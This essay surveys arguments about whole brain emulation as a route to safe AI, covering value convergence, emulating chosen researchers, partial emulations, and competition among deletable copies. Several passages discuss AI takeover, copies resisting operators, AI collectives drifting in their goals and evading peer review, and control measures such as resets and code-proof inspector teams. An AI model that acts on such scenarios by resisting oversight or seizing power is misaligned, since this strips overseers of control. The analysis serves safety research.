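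Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, often think in the same style and read the same blogs as negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would seek an empty one. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which pleasure is best, and each faction would think the universe had been wasted if another got its way.

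None of these people has reflected for centuries, and philosophers have some professional incentive to disagree. But Yudkowsky gives a reason to think more time might not help. If you have a false belief about a bridge, you may find out when it collapses. Nothing corrects your values in that way, and many different sets of values are consistent. His colleague Nate Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a mess of kludges whose final goals depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith observes that human minds fit this description too. Two humans start much closer together than a human and a machine do, but nobody knows how close they need to be.

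The answer also depends on whether there is anything for people to converge on. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, independent researcher Wei Dai sets out six possibilities that he considers plausible. The right-hand column of the table below shows what each would mean for a person who reflects for a very long time.

| What might be true | What the person would arrive at |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover and follow them | The same good answer, whoever the person was |
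| Such facts exist, but only part of each mind responds to them | Shared moral values mixed with personal ones |
| No such facts exist, but there are correct ways to turn jumbled feelings into consistent preferences | The right answer for that person, if he or she reflects correctly |
| There is no correct method, but each person's reflection settles in one place | An answer that the person endorses and others may hate |
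| Reflection never settles reliably, and depends on accidents such as a cup of coffee beforehand | No single answer, even for one person |
| There are no facts about values or even about rationality | Nothing that counts as the right answer |

It would be unimportant which person is emulated only if everyone discovered and followed the same moral facts. If moral facts motivate only part of the mind, much depends on how strong that part is. If each person has their own right answer, an emulation's reflection is reassuring for the person who was copied, but not necessarily for anyone else. A correct method of reflection doesn't help if the emulation is too poor a philosopher to find it or isn't interested.

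If the outcome of reflection depends on accidents, two initially identical copies could want incompatible futures a century later because they met the same arguments in a different order. An operator could test this by restarting a saved copy several times and shuffling its reading list each time. If the copies all ended up with the same values, that would be good evidence that this person's reflection converges, but it would not show that the values were good.

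Yudkowsky replied that his view lies somewhere around the two of Dai's possibilities in which each person has a separate answer. Some readers thought he also believed that humans' answers would largely overlap. These views are compatible, because humans could converge with each other even if intelligent beings in general do not, but someone still has to show that humans would.

Academic philosophers are more sympathetic to the idea of moral facts than Yudkowsky's circle is. *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who noted that 56.3 percent of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey at least leaned towards moral realism, the view that such facts exist. He added that realism fits naturally with the idea that value is simple. If value instead depends on what humans happen to be like, it can easily be complicated, and two people can then differ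 in more ways.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that people might not converge on the same values even if moral realism is true, because the true morality might be too alien to motivate anyone. If there are no moral facts, they argue, people with different starting points are unlikely to arrive at the same very specific values. The convergence they have in mind would require most people with power to understand accurately what makes the future good and care enough to pursue it.

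The Forethought authors think people could still hit a narrow target by aiming for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The comparison is less reassuring if Yudkowsky is right that the world doesn't correct values, since an engineer soon finds out when an aircraft won't fly. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects that the essay takes for granted that people would reach correct moral views by reflecting.

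Most people may not want to reflect in this way, though philosophers tend to know they are confused about ethics and want to find out where they are wrong. Dai thinks morality is largely a status game, in which people hold the views that earn them standing in their group. The journalist Will Storr makes the same case in his book *The Status Game*. He mentions a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous, and another in which people found it easier to believe that God could change the laws of physics than that God could change moral facts. The organ figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who gives a kidney to a brother can hardly do it anonymously. The second finding is more worrying, since people who regard their morality as fixed have little reason to examine it.

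An emulation with this attitude and the ability to edit itself might try to become a better person by removing its doubts. If it had the views of Marie Stopes, the birth control campaigner whom Guardian readers voted Woman of the Millennium, this would mean removing its doubts about eugenics and antisemitism. One person with this worry admitted that part of them feared many futures that humans successfully steer more than one in which a machine simply wipes out life.

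Someone replied in the same discussion that the game affects only which values people profess. They said that people's real values are largely genetic and hard to change, and that philosophers are playing too, in a group that awards status for different things. If so, people's real values may be more alike than their arguments suggest. They also thought that most people do care about others' happiness, but care far more about some people than about others.

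Dai hopes for a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress, that would identify the right way to reflect and be convincing enough for everyone to accept. Nobody has made that breakthrough, so it would be risky to give an emulation power on the assumption that it will work out the right way to reflect afterwards.

### Compromise and other people's boundaries

Ana and Ben could also share the resources without agreeing on values. If each spent half according to their own list, Ana's rating would rise from zero to 50 percent in both cases where Ben's sole rule left her with nothing. In a toy example from the comments on *An even deeper atheism*, everyone wants tasty food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. Any of them would make a terrible dictator, but they could all agree to build a machine that fed everybody.

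Another reader suggested that Ben's list might include Ana getting what she wants, so the harder he pursued his own values, the better he would serve hers. The reader thought it at least plausible that this concern for Ana would survive reflection, if you picked the right person.

Carlsmith (2024) argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* that many people already have something like this concern. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip machine, and being nicer than Clippy means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. Carlsmith discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer owned by extremely slow aliens, whose society had something like factory farming. A fast emulation among humans would be in much the same position. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman was nice and would not slaughter the aliens to get out. Carlsmith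 thinks that if the aliens were peaceful and just used all their resources to make paperclips, Fridman should probably leave them mostly alone, even if he found their civilisation pointless.

Liberal societies forbid murder, theft and coups, but mostly let people waste their own property, so they tolerate stamp collectors and people who listen to noise music. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding sect of humans who spend their money on paperclips and keep boxes of them in the garden. The sect is unusually productive and comes to control most of the future's resources without breaking any rules. Everyone else keeps their rights and a backyard that is enormous by present standards.

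Carlsmith thinks it would still be a catastrophic waste if nearly everything within reach became paperclips, though wrong in a very different way from killing people and taking their things. He also notes that a society could respect property and pass its laws democratically while losing love, joy and even consciousness.

A carefully worked-out morality does not guarantee respect for other people's boundaries. In theory, a utilitarian who wanted as much pleasure as possible would replace human bodies with whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. An ordinary tolerant person might be safer to emulate than someone with a grand and consistent moral theory. But Carlsmith does not claim that reflection naturally leads to tolerance, so a person's present tolerance is only moderate evidence about their values in the distant future.

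Under some values, a share of the future is not worth much. One proposal in the discussion of morality as a status game was to give every living person a private utopia, as isolated as they wished, where nobody could simulate another existing person without consent. Someone objected that a utilitarian would rate this about midway, on a logarithmic scale, between a universe of paperclips and the ideal. If the ideal were worth 10<sup>20</sup> and the paperclips 1, the midpoint would be 10<sup>10</sup>, one ten-billionth of the ideal. The proposer also conceded that owners could fill their utopias with low-status people to lord over.

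Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial convergence followed by trade is more plausible than full agreement, but they see threats as a danger. If Ben knows what Ana finds unbearable, he can threaten to create it unless she gives up part of her share. Such threats could cancel or even reverse the gains from trade.

### If nobody wins outright

Sharing is much easier to arrange when nobody can take everything. Carlsmith sees the problem as partly about the balance of power, because people with different values already live together without trusting each other to rule the universe. Laws, rival interests and the ability to hit back do much to make this possible.

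A commenter on *An even deeper atheism* objected that if powerful agents with different values make the world worse for you, and people's values differ, then every birth harms you slightly. The commenter doubted that you would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even though you would have a larger share of the power, because more people bring more trade and more inventions. The commenter applied the same reasoning to a world of 80 billion human-level agents, 90 percent of them AIs, but warned that it could go very badly if the AIs were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans.

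Another commenter replied that the argument is about extremes, whereas ordinary people overlap in what they want and mostly care about each other. This commenter thought that perhaps 1 percent of people deal with others purely out of self-interest, that they already do enough damage, and that a world where 90 percent did so would be frightening. The first commenter answered that selfish people still have good reasons to trade honestly, because cheats get caught.

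The population argument refutes the idea that a difference in values is harmful in itself, but it is much less reassuring about copies. Babies are born with varied values and almost no power, and they grow up dependent on everyone else. A billion copies of one adult would be an unusually natural coalition, so they fall under the commenter's own exception. Carlsmith likewise thinks the practical benefits of tolerance come largely from agents having comparable power.

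Dividing power might also improve reflection. One reader of Carlsmith's essay did not trust even their present self with unlimited power, and knew no way to reflect well except among peers of similar power. An emulation that could argue only with its own copies would lack such peers, because the copies would tend to find the same bad arguments convincing.

### Why values about oneself raise the stakes

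Ana and Ben disagree about what the world should contain. Indexical values, which refer to the person who holds them, cause conflict even between people who agree on what it should contain. In Carlsmith's example, Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, though both would sincerely say "I should live well". Reflection could lead everyone on Earth to endorse that sentence and still leave them no closer to agreeing on who gets the galaxy.

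If people were all impartial and had similar ideas of a good life, it would hardly matter which of them someone emulated. But people have indexical values, so the choice matters a great deal to Bob, Sally and the people they love. It also matters to strangers, because some people are more selfish than others. If two candidates had identical views about what is good for humanity, but one would spend 99 percent of the available resources on other people and the other would spend 1 percent, strangers would get 99 times as much from the first.

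Selfish wants may run out, which would narrow that gap. Carlsmith treats this as one more convenient hypothesis, and Dearnaley doubts that a dictator would be content with a virtual palace, which counts against it. It looks most doubtful for wants that depend on rank, because someone else has to rank lower however many stars there are to share. One participant in the discussion of private utopias described a utopia that included high status and an especially important part in events for themselves, and acknowledged that not everyone could have these.

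Another of Carlsmith's readers treated a British lottery winner, who had spent lavishly on cocaine and parties, as typical of what most people want. Someone pointed out that he had also given £1 million each to his mother, aunt and sister, and £1.4 million to his ex-wife, who had a new baby. If those figures are right, nearly half of his £9.7 million went to people close to him, which is generous by most standards but did not help strangers. A tabloid's account of one nineteen-year-old is poor evidence about humanity, but this pattern of giving is familiar. An emulation with the same priorities and a galaxy to give away might greatly benefit its family or its country, so rival governments would have good reason to fight over whose brain to scan.

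## Proposals to emulate chosen people, such as safety researchers

Most people who want to use emulations to make AI safer have particular candidates in mind, usually a team of researchers, or else one thoughtful person who would have centuries to think. They hope that good people with enough time would solve problems that everyone else is likely to get wrong.

### Researchers with a head start

In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon makes the case by imagining an arms race. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country. Suppose the leader in a race to build human-level AI had the same lead, developed emulation first and had enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed. The four-year lead would give them 4,000 subjective years to design careful safety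 measures.

Salamon envisions copies of specific individuals, whom she does not name, developing further technology, including AI. Operators could test each copy repeatedly before giving it a carefully chosen role in a larger system, and could reset the copied researchers to a moment of peak productivity whenever they started to feel differently. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching. She calls the vision somewhat dystopian and allows that moral objections might rule it out.

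There is also a practical objection, because OpenMind treated Emma in much the same way, and that treatment gave her reasons to resist. A resentful safety researcher could do more damage than a resentful clerk, because the researcher would be designing the rules that later machines follow.

Salamon sees some advantages even without this treatment. People already know a lot about how humans behave, so they could prepare safeguards before the technology arrived. Copies of one person might find it easier to coordinate, and people who never had to die might be more careful about the long term. She also mentions Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Emulations would speed up along with the computers they ran on, so from their point of view computers would stop getting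 faster, and they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

But slow computers also make the 4,000 years less useful. If training an AI system took three months, the emulated researchers would wait 250 subjective years for the result. They would have plenty of time to think, prove theorems and check each other's work, but could run only about as many large experiments as anyone else could in four years. So the head start is most useful if safety is mainly a theoretical problem. It also ends as soon as the rival has emulations of its own, which it might get by theft. Soviet spies helped shorten the American lead by stealing information about the bomb, and a spy who stole an emulation would give the rival the researchers as well as their findings.

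A participant in an online discussion compared two imagined worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe is friendly, examine its psychology as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, they upload 1,000 of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople. The participant preferred the second because it could survive more mistakes. If a few of the thousand turned out to be sociopaths, the others could stop them.

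This plan depends much more on the majority restraining dangerous members than on the selection process keeping them out. If 1 percent of candidates were sociopaths and nobody could detect them, a group of 1,000 would include about ten, and the chance of including none would be about 1 in 23,000. The other 990 would have to restrain those ten, and Dearnaley's objection about large gaps in intelligence would apply. The participant also conceded that this plan could go wrong in a crueller way than AI could, because a sociopath is more likely than a paperclip maximiser to enjoy torturing people.

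Someone else in the discussion offered a better argument for emulation: it is close to all-or-nothing. AI developers in a hurry can skimp on safety and still build a powerful system. An emulation that works at all as a person should have motives fairly close to the original's, so its makers would gain less by skimping. This argument is persuasive only if an emulation must be faithful to be useful, and critics of emulation deny that.

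Another proposal is to emulate large numbers of people, who need not be experts, before human-level AI arrives. The copies would do ordinary work and supervise AI. A copy running at a thousand times human speed could spend what felt like ten minutes reviewing an AI system's decision and delay it by only 0.6 seconds. Employers who could hire digital people would have less reason to develop AI. A society that had dealt with digital criminals would be used to policing its computers.

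The proposer acknowledged several difficulties. Emulations would need a great deal of hardware, which AI developers could also use. A faster-growing economy might spend more on AI in total even if it spent a smaller share of its income. Digital people would still need breaks, so employers would have good reason to replace them. One reader worried that a sadist with a computer could make many copies of someone and keep them all in agony, and would support slowing down emulation research for that reason alone. The proposer replied that the essay was about whether digital minds should come before or after AI, not whether they should exist, and that fear of such crimes would lead societies to watch their computers more closely.

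### A person who may never need to run

The emulated person could also have no job at all. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned one person's conclusions into a goal for an AI. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find out what it should value instead of giving it a list. The summary in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* comes down to this:

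1. Make a mathematical model of a single human brain.
2. Specify an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on what is good.
3. Let *U* be whatever utility function the brain comes up with, that is, its rule for scoring how good each possible outcome would be.
4. Give the AI the goal of maximising *U*.

*U* then has a more or less precise definition even if nobody can calculate it, just as there is a definite number of primes below some huge number even if nobody can count them. The AI would not necessarily have to run the emulation. It could start on weak hardware by estimating what the person would conclude, and improve its estimates as it became more capable.

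One early reader worried that estimates might not be enough, and that the AI might use up the universe building computers to find the exact answer. Another asked how intelligent the person had to be. A village fool would presumably fail, and this reader wanted some reason to believe that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

The definition also has to pick out the right person. One method would be to record everything that goes into and comes out of a box with someone shut inside, then take the simplest program that fits the record. But Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned that this program might not be a model of the person. If the universe has a very short description, the best description of someone's behaviour might consist mostly of a description of the universe, without separately modelling the person. People also worried that minds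 are fragile, so a small mistake in the model would ruin it. A defender replied that fragility makes the right model easier to find, because the wrong ones quickly make bad predictions.

Even the right person would have to be careful what they thought about. If they spent their centuries working out what the AI would do with each possible answer, the AI might be able to influence the answer and end up with a goal that was easy to satisfy. One participant compared this to the problem of keeping a dangerous AI in a box, but in reverse, because the person is in the box and has to keep the AI out, at least until they understand it well enough to let it in safely.

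Even if nobody interferes with the emulated person, centuries in an artificial environment could warp them in ways nobody predicted, or lead them to use the AI for their own benefit. A critic pointed out that we can already recognise such outcomes as failures, so "good" cannot simply mean whatever this person says at the end. The proposal also offers no way to check the result, so we would have to trust the process.

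Another critic compared the idea to tackling global warming by building a city on the moon whose inhabitants would work on global warming. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a city on the moon has to be built before it is useful, while the AI might only have to reason about the emulation. Christiano considered the proposal the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it was an adequate solution.

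### Values outside familiar conditions

Each of these plans puts a decent person in a situation that no such person has faced before. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai compares people's values with machine-learning systems, which often fail on data unlike their training data, a problem called distributional shift. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be any more reliable.

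Such weaknesses in people are called human safety problems. *Human safety problem*, a page of notes on the idea, describes a human as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands". On this view, a person is "safe" only in the sense of having passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. For a safety researcher, those inputs might be seminars, grant applications and arguments with colleagues. Sudden power over the world would be a distributional shift, and a brilliant argument for doing something monstrous could work as an adversarial example.

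Copying makes the second weakness worse. A manipulator gets only a few attempts to talk a living person into something before that person becomes suspicious. Someone with a stolen copy could try ten thousand arguments on it, restoring it to the same moment each time, and then use the successful one on every other copy. Cautious operators would first use the same method to look for weaknesses, but they would have to find them all.

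One writer illustrated distributional shift with a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures who seem to be sentient. May you shut the game down? Does it make a difference if you save it first but never intend to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game, perhaps on the same computer? Refusing to shut anything down is not a safe policy, because if the creatures don't matter, you could waste enormous resources on them. People's instincts developed without such cases, but an emulated researcher would face them constantly, since every spare copy would raise the same questions.

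Another participant took the opposite view and trusted instinct more than reflection. Someone's grand theory of society may require killing a whole class of people, and then only a gut feeling that this is wrong can stop them. The participant later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other. That seems sensible, but an emulation that can edit itself could remove whichever check it found inconvenient.

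The same writer proposed keeping the emulations in a safe, supportive and familiar virtual environment, with other people for company and no way for outsiders to manipulate them. An AI would have the final goal of doing what this group would want after full reflection. Working that out would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would start by using what it learned from ordinary people as evidence of what the group would say. If the ordinary people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out the group's wishes directly.

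A reader objected that people living through a situation may understand it better than people who reason about it in comfort from a distance. Someone else replied that the emulations could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement. That would work for a trip to a strange city, but the reader doubted that anyone would choose to be waterboarded, even if they needed the experience to decide well for people who might be waterboarded.

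This is an argument from analogy, and people who take it seriously have asked for research into how big the problem is. Nobody designed human values for running a galaxy, which supports the argument. But many people have moved from villages to cities, or from poverty to wealth, without becoming evil. They usually had friends who noticed if they were changing, though, and the emulated researchers would have to rely on each other for that.

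### Choosing candidates for philosophical competence

If the danger is that strange arguments will lead people astray, it makes sense to choose people who are good at judging arguments. The advocate who thinks a typical emulation would care about its original suggested this when a critic asked what would happen if some emulations never worked out what they ought to want. The advocate replied that many people never do so now, and that it would be enough for some emulations to succeed. Once the immediate danger from AI was over, the others would have plenty of time to build an AI that could help them. At worst, the makers would have to choose the first few batches for philosophical competence before scanning them, so that no misconception became permanent.

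The critic feared that people would do terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies, and agreed that selecting whom to emulate would relieve this fear. But many people would oppose selection because the chosen candidates' values would not represent humanity's values or those of the people objecting. The critic thought philosophical competence was strongly associated with atheism, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented among the first emulations. Billions of religious people could reasonably ask why a panel of mostly atheist philosophers should have first say over the future.

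The makers could reduce that problem by choosing the most competent people from each major tradition. They would have to accept some candidates with lower test scores, and someone would still have to decide which traditions counted. Designing the test is harder. Classical and negative utilitarians include very able philosophers who want opposite futures, so a test of reasoning alone would pass both. To design a test that failed one group, the makers would have to assume the answer to the question that the emulations were supposed to settle. Anyone who badly wanted to be chosen would also have a strong incentive to study for the test.

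Competent people aren't necessarily kind. Someone who can follow a long argument to a surprising conclusion may be more likely to act on a bad argument than someone who would dismiss it. But a good philosopher has probably encountered more bad arguments and learned to distrust them. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The critic also asked why the first emulations would upload everybody else once they had power. The plan was at least partly for the advocate's own future, and anyone waiting to be uploaded later would depend on the first emulations' intentions.

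The critic would prefer to halt AI development until philosophers understand how philosophical progress works, and then build an AI assistant that is extremely good at it. The critic found uploading carefully selected candidates somewhat acceptable but a lot scarier, because power might corrupt them, or they might reflect carefully and conclude that they ought to be selfish.

### Safer than AI, but safe enough?

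Some people accept that emulations of chosen people would be safer than a machine-learned superintelligence, but still expect them to destroy the world. In a debate about AI strategy, one participant ranked a moratorium on AI first, emulation second and machine-learned superintelligence last, arguing that uploaded minds would work and act much more like human ones. They wanted to fund emulation research alongside a campaign for a moratorium. An opponent agreed with the ranking but thought that emulation might delay catastrophe by only a few years.

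The opponent was thinking of accidents more than malice. Even the nicest person might obliterate everybody after millions of subjective years with superhuman abilities, through a little physics experiment that went wrong. Or they might upload everyone into a hive mind because their calculations suggested it was for the best, and because it was so boring talking to people at one word per week. (At an ordinary speaking rate, that would mean running about 1.5 million times faster than the people they were talking to.)

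A third participant did not think this justified a high probability of catastrophe. They argued that vastly more capable people would also be much better at spotting and reducing risks, and could make the chance of a fatal mistake tiny. The opponent answered that these people would still be human, and that humans are known for making mistakes.

Keeping the total risk below 10 percent over a million subjective years would require an average risk below about one in ten million per year. No institution on Earth could show that it was that reliable. But the risk could fall over time. If it began at one in ten thousand per year and halved every century, the total would never exceed about 2 percent. So the opponent is right if each year of great power brings some minimum risk that nobody can remove, and the third participant is right if the emulations learn faster than their experiments become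 dangerous. Human history offers little evidence either way, because people have become better at preventing accidents but have also built more dangerous things.

The third participant added that if even augmented humans could not manage, delaying AI would only delay the inevitable. The opponent accepted this and wanted to delay indefinitely, or at least until there was global agreement to go ahead. The third participant would also upload several different minds, to prevent one set of values from dominating. The emulations could then check each other's physics, but any one of them could still run the experiment alone.

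A related dispute is over how a society of AI systems would compare with a society of emulations. One writer imagined going from a single well-behaved AI running at human speed to billions running at a hundred times that speed. The writer expected a collective of emulated humans to go well, and saw no strong reason why the AI collective should go worse. The writer argued that fresh copies, firmly committed to not killing people, would join the AI collective every month and review what the others were doing. If some were building weapons to wipe out humanity, the new copies would notice and intervene.

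A critic expected this to go horrendously. Language models left to talk to each other for a long time often drift into mystical talk about spirals, candles and the void. The writer thought these conversations were unusually aimless, and suggested that new participants who had read only the last few messages could bring the discussion back to the point. They could also be allowed to replace any AI that had started behaving strangely. The critic replied that the same text might affect each newcomer in the same way, and that the systems might pass around useful, persuasive ways of thinking that gradually changed their goals.

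The critic did expect the human collective to stay on course, more because of what emulations are than because of how they are managed. The critic argued that people care about beings with something like their own consciousness. Emulations would perform whatever computation "consciousness" refers to, so as they learned more, they would probably extend their concern in roughly the directions we would. The critic was fairly confident that language models do not perform that computation, so expected their concern to spread to something else. Promises from the models would not help much, since humans don't apply their own rules about lying when they deal with pets or bedbugs.

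This is a reason to prefer emulations, but a weaker one than the critic suggests. Humans have the right sort of consciousness and still keep chickens in cages. Nobody has watched a society of emulations talk among themselves for a thousand years, so the comparison is between AI conversations that people have seen go strange and emulated ones that they can only imagine. The monthly newcomers would be a good idea in either case. For emulations, they could be fresh copies of the original scan, who would notice at once if their older selves had come to believe something appalling, but who might also be especially easy for those older selves to persuade.

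### Partial emulations would come first

The most direct objection to emulating safety researchers is that the work might cause the disaster before any emulated researchers exist to prevent it. A critic of emulation research argues that any project would produce partial emulations before it produced a faithful human copy. These programs would reproduce some of what makes brains powerful without reproducing a person. Examples include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and a working model of a mouse's cortex. AI developers could take such a part, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes. The critic thinks that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be wonderful but solving between 5 and 95 percent of them would be quite bad, and that a project that seemed successful would most likely end up in that range.

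The temptation to fill gaps in a scan with trained components makes this worse, because it is much easier to train a component to be useful than to make it match a particular human. The copy might behave like the original for 30 seconds, then gradually become something else as the artificial parts do more of the learning. A project could avoid this danger by leaving out learning, but that would severely limit the research an emulated researcher could do.

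One neuroscience-minded reader agreed with the objection to emulating a whole human, but thought that mapping the brain's wiring was different. In this reader's view, the cortex runs broadly the same learning algorithm throughout, and tens of thousands of papers have already described small pieces of it, so a map of the whole brain would add little that AI developers could use. The reader thought it would add more about the regions behind innate drives, such as loneliness and compassion. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise about ten a year, so at the present rate they would need centuries to cover them all.

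Another reader thought the worry was irrelevant, because AI companies have no trouble making their systems more capable without help from neuroscience. The critic replied that if emulated researchers are going to save the world from AI, they must be able to do something that existing AI cannot. Whoever builds them will have put that ability into a computer, probably in some partial form first, and the companies can take it. This reply works well against plans in which emulations outthink the AI industry, but less well against plans in which they only supervise it, since a supervisor with no unusual abilities could still be valuable because its motives are known.

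The same reader suggested starting with flies and mice and working up through small primates. Ordinary scientists can check whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse more easily than they can check whether an AI has good values. The reader also expected that an emulated chimpanzee, if it somehow became superintelligent, would treat us better than a scaled-up language model would. The critic replied that this did not matter much, because somebody else could take the chimpanzee's brain and train it into something worse.

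The critic considers it implausible that a single project could keep its partial emulations secret until the human one was ready, because the science would be so long and difficult. Even a team that tried to copy a brain without understanding it would have to invent tools for copying any piece of a brain, and people who left the team would take that knowledge with them. There would certainly be buyers for it. The critic points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one of the neuroscientists hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm.

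It is unclear how much partial emulations would help AI developers. The critic concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. The record fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that brains are not much use to people who build AI. The critic also allows that if companies like Flourish had already worked out the dangerous algorithms, an emulation project would have little left to reveal, and racing to finish it could make sense.

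Salamon saw the same difficulty in the technologies that emulation needs. Progress in hardware, brain imaging or computational neuroscience also speeds up brain-like AI. Within the argument, she was most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation come first.

### The second transition

Even if emulation came first, with the right people running on the right computers, Salamon says the result is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design an AI, emulated ones can design it faster, so a world with emulations ends up with either synthetic AI or a lasting halt to research. Writers who follow Bostrom call the step from emulations to synthetic AI the second transition. A world that starts with emulations faces two dangerous transitions, rather than the one it would face by going straight to AI.

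Call the risk of catastrophe from the arrival of emulations *a*, the risk from the second transition *b*, and the risk from going straight to AI *r*. Emulation first is safer only if

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) < *r*.

If *r* is 30 percent and *a* is 10 percent, then *b* has to be below about 22 percent, so the emulated researchers have to make AI considerably safer just to offset the risk of creating them.

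They might well do so, since they would have more time. Salamon thinks our chances are, on balance, probably better with emulation, though she concludes only that it is worth investigating. Another supporter suggests that emulations could form a single authority that controls the pace of AI development everywhere, then spend billions of subjective years learning to build AI safely. That would make the second transition much less dangerous. But it would also give the emulations decisive power, which they might not use safely, so some of the risk would just move from *b* to *a*.

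A sceptic answered that emulations would be no saner than the rest of us. Fast researchers who were no wiser than the present ones could bring forward the dangerous kind of AI as easily as the safe kind, and they would be under pressure to build the dangerous kind. The advocate who wanted to select for philosophical competence expects emulated human brains to use hardware less efficiently than other AI, so a firm or country employing emulations could fall behind one that did not. The advocate would like to run emulations fast enough to do safety research at a hundred times the present speed, but is comfortable with this plan only if governments can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI. Without a pause, the emulations would have to work out how to improve themselves safely while competing with everybody else.

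The calculation should also include the partial-emulation objection, because most attempts to reach emulation first might fail. If the emulated researchers would cut the risk of the second transition to 10 percent, and the other figures above stay the same, the total risk with emulation first is 19 percent. But a failed attempt might speed up AI and raise the risk of going straight to AI from 30 to 33 percent. In that case, the attempt is worth making only if it has at least a 21 percent chance of success (3 divided by 14). All of these numbers are invented, but in this example a fairly small amount of damage from failure means that the attempt needs about a one-in-five chance of success. Brain mapping is still so far from a whole mouse that such a chance looks very optimistic without a halt to AI research lasting decades.

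Salamon mentions that a partly controlled AI could develop emulation, and the emulations could then design a more sophisticated AI. This might save decades of neuroscience research. But the first AI would fill the gaps in the scan, so its makers would need some way to tell whether it had produced the researcher they chose or only a convincing imitation.

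## What copying, editing and competition would do to values

Even if the makers of an emulation chose a kind and careful person, most of the copies could have different aims a few years later. Some copies would get more hardware than others, and the traits that helped them get it would become more common. This would change the population's values even if no individual copy's values changed.

### Copies that accept deletion

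Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examines one trait that competition might favour, a willingness to die for one's group. His argument begins with wages. As long as an emulation earns more than the rent on its computer, someone can profit by making another copy. More copies push wages down and rents up until a worker earns just enough to cover its rent. If that happens at a dollar an hour, a rival whose copies produce $1.10 of work an hour can offer $1.05 for the same computer and still make money, and the ordinary worker can no longer afford the hardware it needs to run.

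Copies that accept deletion would have this kind of advantage. People work badly when tired or bored, and not at all when asleep. An employer could keep going back to an emulation's most productive moment, as OpenMind did with Emma, but start a fresh copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than about an hour, but a copy that cared about its own survival would prefer to escape.

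The larger gains would come from experiments. A group could teach a million copies of the same emulation in different ways, test them, use the best one as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some discoveries would work only on copies of the person they came from, which would give those copies an advantage that nobody else could reproduce.

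Deleting copies would also keep values stable, since a copy's values would have little time to drift if a fresh copy replaced it after a week of work. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism", a term biologists use for ant colonies, when its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Some humans might make good members. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country. The survey is weak support, because it asked about a person's successor, not about a sibling copy that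 lives on after this one dies. But Shulman's argument works even if only a few people feel this way, because their copies will soon be the majority if they outbid everyone else's.

Even selfish people might produce selfless copies. Suppose a woman is about to copy herself and cares equally about both of the people she will become. If each cares only about herself, they may cheat each other, which is bad by the original woman's present standards. So she has a reason to train herself beforehand so that her copies will care about each other.

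### Stronger governments and cheaper wars

Shulman takes two dangers from Bostrom. A group of emulations with objectionable values could take over the world, or unrestrained competition could gradually remove happiness, humour and consciousness from it. Superorganisms would make the first more likely and the second less likely, because they could coordinate unusually well. This would make it easier to create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

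A government could staff its army, civil service and police with billions of copies of one saved emulation, and replace each copy before its opinions changed. It could have an officer for every other resident. Shulman notes that such a force could suppress weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, but could also keep a totalitarian state in power permanently.

Two governments of this kind could make treaties that ordinary states cannot enforce. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering. The teams could examine every citizen on either side for violations, and any inspector could raise the alarm. Inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would leave no room for codes, and operators would regularly restore them to an earlier state so that they could not pass on military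 secrets. Rival powers could use such teams to stop each other from making reckless edits to emulations, and to prevent a race into space in which colonists used nearly all the resources they found to travel faster.

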